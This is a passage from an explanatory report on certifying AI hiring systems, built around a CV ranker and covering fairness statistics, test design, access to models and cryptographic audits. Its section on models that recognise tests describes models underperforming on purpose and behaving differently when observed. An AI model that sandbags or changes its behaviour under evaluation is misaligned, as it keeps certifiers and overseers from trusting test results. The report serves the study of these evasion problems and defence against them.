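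Which evidence is strongest depends on the claim. Testing the ranker cannot establish that a named director answers for its errors, but correspondence showing that the director corrected some of them would be good evidence. Interviews are weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but they are useful for finding problems. If a support agent mentions that the notices are switched off for large customers, the assessor should take that seriously, because the agent had no reason to invent it.

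A scheme that accepts written policies as its only evidence is easy to pass, because it doesn't check whether they are followed. The platform could have a well-written rule on notices but software that sends them only to people who apply through its own site. If 7,000 of the 10,000 applicants scored last month came through employers' websites, those 7,000 would have received no notice. An assessor who reads only the rule would still pass the platform, though comparing the log of scored applicants with the log of notices sent would reveal the failure within an hour. The same scheme would reject a small competitor that sends every notice but never wrote the rule down.

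The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that checking only processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) goes further and argues that every assessment must test the finished model on independent random samples, against minimum performance requirements set according to risk. The paper draws on a catalogue that the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA developed with two Austrian research partners. TÜV AUSTRIA sells a certificate based on such tests, so it benefits if others accept the argument, but the argument is sound for any claim about what a system does.

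An assessor usually has several kinds of evidence and must combine them. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has assessors gather technical data, documentation and operational data for each criterion. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), they then use this material to argue that the system meets the requirement. Writing out the argument helps to expose gaps, such as the jump in the policy-only file from "the platform has a rule" to "applicants receive their factors".

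### From legal requirement to technical method

Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certifier CertX built a Swiss scheme to connect legal requirements, mainly those of the EU AI Act, with specific tests. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes how the team derived objectives from 38 regulatory and standards documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method.

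The worked example is a system that classifies images of skin lesions. The legal requirement is transparency, and the assessment has three steps. The applicant first defines who needs to understand the system, here physicians and the developer. It then decides what kind of explanation each needs. Physicians need reasons for individual results, and the developer also needs an account of the model's general behaviour. Finally, the applicant chooses suitable methods and justifies the choice. One method chosen here is SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input pushed the result up or down.

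SHAP could do the same for the CV ranker and show how many points Ms Jones lost because of the employment gap. But the first step largely determines the rest. The skin-lesion example leaves patients off the list, on the grounds that the application may need to be explainable only to physicians. If the platform listed only recruiters and developers, it could complete all three steps without explaining anything to a jobseeker.

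*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues, describes a later version with 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Transparency accounts for 29 of the objectives and reliability for 36. The team identified 95 technical methods for assessing transparency, explainability, reliability, robustness, safety and security, and selected 50 for empirical testing. The paper also gives 95 as the number of methods for reliability alone, so it is unclear how many deal with transparency.

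The scheme gives assessors a named procedure to run, which the VCIO model and IEEE's published criteria mostly lack. It also automates part of the work by rerunning the tests when the model or data changes, which would suit a ranker with a new version every few months.

The workflow suits the ranker less well in other ways. It did not yet cover fairness or data privacy, and Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues point out that fairness has no universally accepted metrics. They tried the workflow on images of skin lesions and of vehicles at construction sites, not on CVs. A technical method also still requires judgement. In the skin-lesion example, Denzel and colleagues compare the SHAP map with what physicians look for and conclude that the values "seem to support" those rules of thumb. A certifier would still have to decide how close the match must be.

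### Combining the results

Once the assessor has judged each criterion, the scheme needs a rule for combining the verdicts. The strictest rule requires the applicant to meet every criterion. Buyers can easily understand this rule, but it means that a missing page in a manual blocks the certificate just as a missing explanation does. This puts pressure on the scheme owner to keep every criterion easy to meet.

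Weighted totals avoid that problem and create a worse one. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100 and the ranker gets these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data documented | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Model and its limits described | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Named director answers for errors | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Applicants told their main factors | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 74 |

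The ranker passes with 74 points although no applicant learns why they got their score. Giving the last criterion more weight would only partly solve this. With a pass mark of 70, completely failing one criterion rules out a pass only if that criterion is worth more than 30 points, and at most three criteria can be worth that much. Raising the pass mark to 90 lowers the necessary weight to just over 10 points, which allows up to nine such criteria, but a system that partly fails one of them can still pass. It is simpler to make some criteria essential and require systems to meet each one.

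Graded labels give more information than a pass, but they also depend on how the indicators are combined. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a grade from A to G for each ethical value. It compared two ways of setting the grade. One is to average the indicators, as schools do with marks, so that a good result makes up for a bad one. The other is to set minimum requirements, as water-quality ratings do, so that a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered every indicator necessary.

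Hauschke and Hildebrandt chose rounded averages for the later specification. They added a safeguard, the "negative anchor", an indicator that lowers its whole criterion to G if it is itself rated G. But none of the transparency indicators is a negative anchor, so a G on one of them is averaged with the other grades. An A scores 0 and a B scores 1, so a G would score 6 if the scale continues in steps of one. The criterion on intelligibility has four indicators. Suppose the ranker gets an A for its choice of model, an A for technical explainability, a B for the recruiters' interface and a G for its explanations to jobseekers. The average is 7/4, or 1.75, which rounds to 2, a C. If the other three transparency criteria all earn an A, the overall average is 2/4, or 0.5. The specification rounds this up to 1, so the employer sees a B for transparency, whereas a rule based on the worst indicator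 would give a G.

A label also doesn't necessarily mean that the product passed anything. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) criticizes the VCIO approach for setting no prerequisites for building a label from its scores. The specification leaves companies, users and governments to set their own minimum levels. An employer who relies on such a label should therefore set a minimum for each indicator that matters and ask for the individual grades.

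IEEE requires that the assessor make no critical findings on the mandatory requirements and that the applicant reach a minimum overall score, usually 3 out of 5. This is a good structure if the scheme defines "critical" before the assessment. For the CV ranker, failing to tell job applicants the main factors in their ranking should count as critical, whatever the overall score.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

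In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to put the whole process into one set of tools. The team works at Carnegie Mellon University, and its funders include NIST and a research centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC. They call the process "assurance" because it is meant to help organisations improve as well as to find fault. The set of tools has four components.

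A responsibility matrix lists six groups of people, from leaders and developers to end users and affected communities. It sets them against the stages of a system's life, from the decision to use AI at all to monitoring after release. The assessor fills in who was responsible for what. For the ranker, a blank under monitoring might show that nobody checks whether the notices still go out after an update.

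The interview protocol has questions for each group at each stage, such as what a person was responsible for and what tools or processes they used to do it. The assessor should also collect data, code, models and documentation.

A maturity matrix then grades the process and its outcome separately, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The separation is useful because a careful team can still build a poor system. But some of the wording leaves room for the kind of disagreement that the two assessors had over Ms Jones's notice. On one item, for example, a system is basic if it aligns with "some" existing best practices and intermediate if it aligns with "most".

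Using the report template, the assessor gives the entire system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor had inadequate access, and the others range from non-compliance with baseline expectations to compliance with best practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea because a supplier that withholds its logs can't get the benefit of the doubt.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems: a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already shut down, and a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They revised the prototype between the two cases, so the second was not a repeat of the first.

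The interviews revealed several problems. The firm had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was feasible. Its designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information on what the model did for people downstream but could not get it. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people knew, and one interviewee struggled to recall work from long before. These gaps are a good reason to start assessing early and to keep records as the work is done.

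The team also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the prototype and asked for their views. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Some worried that assessors would judge inconsistently, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

Kim and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They also collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the pilots tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes. An assessor with only those eleven interviews should probably have reported inadequate access on the prototype's own scale.

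## Testing how the system behaves

To find out how the CV ranker treats applicants, a certifier has to run CVs through it and measure the results. The certifier can only test a sample, but it can calculate how far chance might have shifted the result. No calculation can correct for testing the wrong CVs, so the certifier has to choose the test set carefully first.

### Choosing the test set

The platform will probably offer its own test set, but if any of those CVs were in the training data, the ranker will do better on them than on new ones. Engineers can also, in effect, train on the test set without any dishonesty, by adjusting every new version until it does well on the same 2,000 CVs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the case where developers have already calibrated a system to pass its test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026)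 recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, because public ones lose their value over time.

The certifier can get unseen data for the CV ranker fairly simply. The platform freezes the version under assessment, and the certifier draws a random sample from the applications that arrive afterwards. Some applicants will have used the platform before, so the certifier should check whether the results change when they are excluded. If 5% of applications are for nursing posts, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50, so a certifier who wants a separate result for nursing will have to sample more nursing applications.

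Test cases written for a test are often unlike real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of shared wording, similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts but 0.057 between the test prompts and the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But as Kaur points out, a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on failures with another kind, unless there is reason to think the system handles both alike. If the platform's staff test the ranker on 500 tidy one-column CVs they wrote themselves, the results are weak evidence of how it will rank applicants who use tables, photographs and two columns.

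### A fairness test with 1,300 applicants

IEEE accepts in its specification for algorithmic bias that nobody can avoid bias completely, because every input correlates at least slightly with some protected characteristic. A fairness criterion therefore needs a tolerance. The best-known one comes from the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), under which federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

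Suppose the certifier samples about 25 vacancies with 1,000 male and 300 female applicants. It counts applicants as selected if they are among the twenty or so whose CVs the recruiter is likely to read. The ranker selects 400 of the men and 90 of the women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the selection ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. But another sample would have given a somewhat different ratio. The certifier can estimate how different as follows:

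1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio, because sampling errors are more symmetrical on a log scale. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288.
2. Find the variance of each group's log rate. A rate p from n applicants has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the logarithm divides this by p², approximately, which leaves (1 − p)/(np), or the share not selected divided by the number selected. This gives 0.6/400 = 0.0015 for men and 0.7/90 = 0.0078 for women.
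3. Add the two variances, which gives 0.0093, and take the square root. The standard error is 0.096.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.288. The limits are −0.476 and −0.099.
5. Convert back from logarithms. The 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.91.

If the certifier repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true ratio. Most of the uncertainty comes from the women's rate, because the ranker selected only 90 women, so testing another 1,000 men would barely narrow the interval.

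The calculation treats applicants as independent, but they aren't quite, because applicants for the same vacancy compete for the same twenty places. The certifier can check how much the ratio varies by redrawing whole vacancies at random thousands of times and recalculating it each time, although with only 25 vacancies this is still a rough guide.

The interval includes 0.8, so the sample does not establish that the true ratio is below four-fifths. But it excludes 1, so there is good evidence that the ranker selects women at a lower rate. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual US test, which requires that the observed ratio be below 0.8 and that the difference between the rates be statistically significant. The paper tests significance by pooling the groups, which here gives a rate of 490/1,300, or 37.7%. If both groups shared that rate,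 the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 percentage points. The actual difference of 10 points is 3.1 standard errors, above the required 1.96. The ranker therefore shows adverse impact on this test even though the interval includes 0.8, because the difference must be significant relative to equality, not to four-fifths.

The certifier could write something like this: "In our sample, version 3 selected women at 75% of the rate for men (95% interval: 62% to 91%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The sample is too small to establish whether the ratio in ordinary use is above or below 80%." If the true ratio is about 75%, showing that it is below 80% would take around 11,000 applicants in the same proportions.

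Whether the ranker passes depends on a rule that the scheme owner should have set beforehand. If a system fails only when the whole interval is below 0.8, the ranker passes, and the platform has a reason to supply as few CVs as possible. Requiring the whole interval to be above 0.8 seems better, since the platform is the one claiming to be fair, but this takes a large sample. Even with observed rates of 40% and 36%, a ratio of 0.9, the certifier would need about 910 applicants in each group.

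The EEOC's guidelines allow for sampling error. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and the agencies may then look at a longer period. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks that include hiring, the impact ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons, where the agent selected 50% of the profiles with names typical of white men and 65% of those with names typical of black women. But the test used only 24 invented profiles, and the paper treats the result as a screening statistic. In very large samples, even small differences can be significant, as *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) points out. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 40% and 38.5% differ significantly, although the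 ratio is 0.96. A certifier should report both the ratio and its confidence interval.

### Which applicants to compare

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022 by scoring how applicants played online games, and it had tried to remove bias from every model it built. Across all positions, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

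This is strong evidence for testing the CV ranker separately for each kind of job, a distinction that the guidance on New York City's hiring-audit law does not address. But running many separate tests produces false alarms. A certifier who runs 100 significance tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair ranker should expect about five. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the share of false alarms among the flagged positions. Without it, the figure would have been 17.6%. They also lacked data on race for about 60% of applicants, and think they underestimated the total adverse impact as a result.

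The selection ratio also ignores qualifications. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists the equal opportunity difference, which compares selection rates among well-qualified applicants only. Suppose recruiters who have not seen the scores judge 250 of the 1,000 men and 60 of the 300 women to be well qualified. If the ranker selected 200 of these men and 42 of these women, the rates are 80% and 70%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The certifier needs a trustworthy judgement of who is qualified, and it cannot rely on the platform's past hiring decisions because they may contain the bias it is testing for.

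The EEOC's guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so they would not by themselves lead a certifier to compare older women with older men. They may also be rescinded. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to rescind them, though they were still in force. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. A scheme owner who wants to use the four-fifths threshold should therefore include both the threshold and the groups to compare in the scheme's own criteria.

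### How much a clean run is worth

Some failures are easy to count. Suppose the certifier wants to know how often the ranker misreads a CV and omits a job the applicant held. The certifier draws 299 CVs at random, checks each by hand and finds no failures.

If a system's true failure rate were p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 299 clean trials is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. A certifier that sees 299 clean trials can therefore report a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. To report a rate below 0.1%, it would need 2,995 clean trials. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level.

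If the platform scores 10,000 applicants a month, a limit of 1% allows almost 100 misread CVs each month. Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight public test sets for language models and found that most were large enough to detect harms that occur about 1% of the time, but far too small to detect rare ones. A model that misbehaves in one case in 1,000 would show no misbehaviour 73% of the time on a set of 313 prompts.

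Good systems can also fail the test. A ranker that misreads 0.5% of CVs is well within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A platform whose ranker fails will want another attempt. If the certifier draws a new sample each time and disregards earlier results, a ranker with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The certifier should either report every attempt or agree in advance on a larger test that allows some failures, such as one failure in 473 trials, which supports the same 1% limit.

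These figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 299 CVs are about 30 originals with ten variations of each. If the ranker reads one variation correctly, it will probably read the others correctly too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With ten variations and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 299 trials are then equivalent to about 157 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation.

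The certifier must also notice the failures. If its staff catch only half of the misread CVs, 299 trials with no detected failures support a limit of about 2%. The limit applies only to the kind of CV in the sample. If the platform later starts accepting scanned documents, the certifier has no result for them and will have to test again.

### Testing an explanation

Ms Jones has a notice telling her that a fourteen-month gap between jobs lowered her score to 41. To check this, the certifier changes the gap and runs the CV again. It needs only to submit CVs and see the scores, but it is surprisingly hard to change one thing at a time:

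| Change to Ms Jones's CV | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Extend the earlier job by fourteen months to fill the gap | 53 |
| Move everything before the gap fourteen months later | 50 |
| Add a short training course | 43 |
| Remove a hobby | 41 |

The first edit closes the gap but also gives her more experience. The second keeps her experience the same but makes her look about a year younger. Neither would be convincing alone, but both raised the score by a similar amount, which suggests that the gap lowered it by about ten points. The last two edits are for comparison, because a notice that names the gap is misleading if it omits something that matters more.

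A general account of the model cannot replace this test. In the Swiss scheme that Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues describe, one way to explain a simple linear model's decision is to name the input with the largest coefficient, or weight. But the weights are the same for every applicant. If experience has the largest weight and Ms Jones has an average amount of it, experience did little to set her apart, and the notice should name the gap.

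The certifier also needs to test enough notices. In the earlier example, 97 of 100 notices named the right factors, so the ranker met the requirement of 95 and passed the test as written. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%, so the certifier can't claim that at least 95% of all notices are right. Supporting that claim would take several hundred notices.

Whether applicants understand the notice is a separate question. Asking them if it was clear is a poor way to find out, since people often think they have understood something when they haven't. The earlier test, in which 20 jobseekers had to point to the relevant part of the CV, is better, but a second group should take the same test with only the CV and the score. If 16 of 20 jobseekers answer correctly with the notice and 14 of 20 guess correctly without it, the notice has probably contributed little. With a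 sample of only 20, a result of 16 correct is also compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

### General-purpose models and agents

If the platform replaces its scoring model with a general-purpose language model, the same CV might score 41 in the morning and 47 in the afternoon, because these models often produce different outputs from the same input. The certifier then has to run each CV several times and report how much the score varies. For Ms Jones, that variation may decide whether a recruiter reads her CV.

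Repeated runs make results easy to misread. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts, and the model gave a harmful response to four of them, or 1.2%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. A certifier should state what it counted as one trial, and should not present 100 CVs run ten times each as 1,000 independent trials.

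An agent is harder to test because its tasks are open-ended. If the platform's agent also writes to applicants and arranges interviews, it can do the job in many acceptable ways. Some failures are still clear-cut, such as rejecting an applicant without a recruiter's approval. Others, such as a disrespectful letter, need human judgement, so at least two people should grade the letters separately and the certifier should report how often they agree. Kaur notes that a stricter grading rule produces a higher failure rate for the same model. The certifier therefore has to report the rule beside the result.

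Skilled attackers can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but their trials need to be counted differently. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the prompts depend on one another. A buyer told that testers sent an agent thousands of adversarial prompts should ask how many separate campaigns they ran.

The value of a failed attack as evidence also depends on how well the attack distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value (0.1 divided by 0.9). If the attack would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the odds fall only to two-thirds. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, testers have to try the attack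 on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

### When a model recognises the test

The calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A conventional ranker cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use, but its supplier could secretly connect the certifier's account to a better version. The certifier can guard against this by sending its CVs through an ordinary employer's account.

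Some general-purpose models can recognise a test and, as Kaur notes, may deliberately underperform in it, for instance by hiding a dangerous ability. There is also evidence that models respond to who seems to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so testers can't rely on the reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised someone.

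A larger sample does not solve the problem of models recognising tests. Suppose a model fails in 3% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Its failure rate under test is 0.3%, so it has about a 41% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. The certifier would then report a failure rate below 1%, when the rate in ordinary use is 3%. If the model recognised every test, even a million trials without a failure would establish nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

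Test cases that closely resemble real work should help, as should checking a sample of what the model does for actual customers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not let people anticipate new problems. A certifier of an agent probably needs both live samples and staged tests. Live samples can show whether the agent behaves as it did in the tests, while staged tests can cover dangerous situations that have not yet come up.

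Without the live samples, the certificate should cover only what happened under test. The certifier can defend the statement "Version 3 produced no failures in 299 test cases, drawn at random from applications received in March." To say "Version 3 fails in fewer than 1% of cases," the certifier also needs evidence that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

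## Testing without exposing trade secrets

A certifier can measure the CV ranker's selection rates by submitting CVs and reading the scores. Other checks need the model itself, its code or its training data, and the platform may refuse to hand these over because they are trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Some methods let the certifier test a model without seeing it.

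### What the platform wants to protect

The platform will mainly want to protect the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the code around the model, the past hiring decisions used to train it, and the factors that raise or lower a score. The training data contains personal information about past applicants, so the platform has legal as well as commercial reasons to guard it.

A company with an AI system that ranks job applicants wants to keep the model's weights from competitors, who could use them to copy the ranker, and the ranking factors from applicants, who could tailor their CVs to them. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025) note in *La transparencia algorítmica* that public bodies also sometimes withhold information so that people cannot evade the effects of an automated decision.

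How much the certifier has to see depends on the question:

| Question about the CV ranker | What the certifier needs | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does it select women at a lower rate? | Scores for test CVs | Little |
| Does Ms Jones's notice name the right factors? | Scores for altered CVs | Little, unless there are very many |
| Can odd text in a CV push its author to the top? | Scores, and preferably the weights | A rival could copy the ranker |
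| Has it inferred applicants' sex from other details? | The model's internal calculations | A rival could reconstruct part of the model |
| Do other rules reorder the list after scoring? | The code | A rival learns how the product works |
| Did the past hiring decisions favour men? | The training data | A rival gains the data, and past applicants lose their privacy |

Publishing its weights might ruin a hiring platform, but that doesn't justify withholding them from a certifier's inspector, who can examine them in a locked room. The certifier also has to keep its test CVs secret from the platform.

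### Documents, queries and visits

The cheapest arrangement is for the platform to send documents under a confidentiality agreement, since the expense is mostly the time of lawyers and the people who read the documents. The certifier sees only what the platform chooses to send, which is weak evidence of how the ranker behaves. The platform has to trust the certifier's staff, because it can seek penalties for a leak under the agreement but can't undo one. The certifier should also make sure the agreement allows it to report a failure.

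Black-box access lets a tester submit inputs and see outputs but not the model, code or training data. It is inexpensive and gives direct evidence of behaviour, provided the queries reach the same version that employers use. However, the outputs can reveal how the model works. If the ranker added up 50 weighted inputs and a constant, anyone with exact scores for 51 suitably varied CVs could solve for every weight. This is harder if scores are rounded and much harder if the ranker is a large neural network, but a platform can still reasonably limit the number of queries and forbid the certifier to reuse the outputs.

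Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that certifiers should often ask for more than the ability to query a system. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI models had worked mainly through queries. Their main objection is that queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. For example, testing a screening system on a random sample of CVs can put an upper limit on how often common errors occur, but would probably miss a phrase that pushes one CV in a million to the top.

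A tester with full access to the model's inner workings, known as white-box access, can search for such a phrase much more efficiently. The tester can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would move the score, then follow the changes that raise it most. White-box access also lets the tester look for signs of what the model has inferred about a person. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. A certifier could check in the same way whether the CV ranker's internal calculations reveal which applicants are women. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

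*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that black-box tests work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The two papers differ in emphasis, but neither claims that queries can answer everything. For the CV ranker, queries are enough for the selection rates and for Ms Jones's notice. They are a poor way to look for rare triggers, and they cannot show what was in the training data.

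For deeper tests, the platform can invite the certifier to its own premises. Inspectors work on the platform's machines and take away notes but no weights or data. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. An inspector can follow up surprises on the spot, for instance by opening the code that reorders the list. But visits take skilled people's time on both sides, and the certifier has to trust that the machine it was shown runs the version employers use.

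Remote access can achieve some of this more cheaply. The platform could give the certifier a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. However, some combinations of internal results are enough to reconstruct the model's weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

Researchers have since done much work on how to run deeper tests without giving anyone the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, lists secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and recomputation among its subjects.

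### Tests inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run a certifier's tests on a supplier's model when neither side trusts the other. For the CV ranker, it would work like this:

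1. The environment starts from published software. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software it is running, and both sides check the statement.
2. The platform uploads the encrypted ranker. The certifier uploads its encrypted test CVs and test program.
3. The program runs the CVs through the ranker and releases one overall result, such as a selection ratio of 0.75.
4. The chip signs a record that ties this result to fingerprints of the ranker, the program and the CVs. A public log stores the record.

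A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight gives a different code, so the log identifies the tested version without revealing it. The certifier can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the platform the CVs. The platform should still check what the test program is allowed to release, since a badly written or malicious program could include part of the model in its results.

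The prototype ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors inside Amazon's secure environment. It processed 1.84 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor outside that environment. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At those rates, 1,300 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about eight days and cost about $75. That is slow but affordable, and a conventional CV-ranking model would be much smaller and faster.

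The model also had to be compressed to fit. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version outside, although the two also differed in how much text they could process at once. A certifier would have to ask which version customers get. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with secure environments could cut the extra cost to as little as five times.

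Both sides still have to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments. Running the test on several makers' hardware would protect the result, since readers could choose which maker to trust. But it would also put the secrets at greater risk, because a breach of any one environment could leak them.

### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

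A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The platform could use one to prove the ranker's test result without showing anyone the weights and without relying on a chip maker. The audit has four steps:

1. **The platform commits to a model.** It computes a short code from the weights of version 3, mixed with some random numbers, and publishes the code. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, and the platform cannot find a different model that fits the same code.
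2. **The certifier fixes the test.** It chooses the 1,300 CVs and the rule that decides who counts as selected. It must do this after the platform has committed, or the platform could adjust the ranker to pass.
3. **The platform proves the result.** It runs the CVs and gets the selection ratio of 0.75 from the earlier fairness test. It then produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to these CVs under this rule, give exactly this ratio.
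4. **Anyone checks the proof.** This takes the published code, the test, the result and the proof, but not the weights.

The checker can verify the proof without repeating the calculation. The platform translates every multiplication and addition in the ranker into equations and then into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The checker picks a point at random from 2^64 possibilities and tests whether the two sides of the claim match there. A false claim passes this test with probability at most d/2^64, which is less than one in 10^16 for a polynomial of degree 1,000.

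A common technique called sumcheck applies this idea to long sums, which make up most of a neural network's computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), it reduces checking a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, each with a fresh random challenge, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds. In practice, a hash function usually generates the challenges, so the platform can publish one proof instead of answering every reader's questions.

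The platform has to see the CVs to run them, so the certifier can use each test set only once. The CVs also contain personal data, so the certifier may have to publish a code for the test set instead of the CVs themselves. Outsiders could then confirm the arithmetic but would have to trust the certifier about what was in the test.

A platform that gets a bad result can decline to publish the proof, so the certifier should record every commitment and every test it issues, and count a missing proof as a failure.

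### A faster proof of a weaker claim

Proving every score is expensive, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, found a way to avoid it. Their system takes the secret weights and some summary statistics about the applicants, and proves an upper limit on the difference between two groups. For the simplest type of model they cover, logistic regression, the limit is

0.25 × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + 0.5 × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

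Here wᵢ is the weight on input i, δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages on that input, and Δᵢ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. The result limits the difference between the groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the ranker used only the length of an employment gap, scaled from 0 to 1, with a weight of −0.8. Women average 0.3 and men 0.1. One man has the longest possible gap, which puts him 0.9 from the men's average, the largest such distance in either group. The first term is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the second is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36. They add up to 0.40, so the proof would establish that the groups' average scores differ by no more than 40 points out of 100, when the real difference is about 4.

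Zhang and colleagues report that their limits correlate closely with the measured fairness of the models they tried, so the method might help to compare two rankers. But a scheme owner could not use it in place of a selection ratio, because it concerns average scores and a recruiter reads only the top twenty CVs.

The method is fast. A proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. The summary statistics can also come from a third party's secret data, with a separate proof that they are correct, so the platform never sees the test set. The person checking learns the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, but the platform can disguise this by padding the model with dummy parts.

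### What proofs can handle now

The largest language model in zkLLM, a landmark system from 2024, had 13 billion parameters. Proving one pass over 2,048 tokens took almost 15 minutes. Progress since then has been fast.

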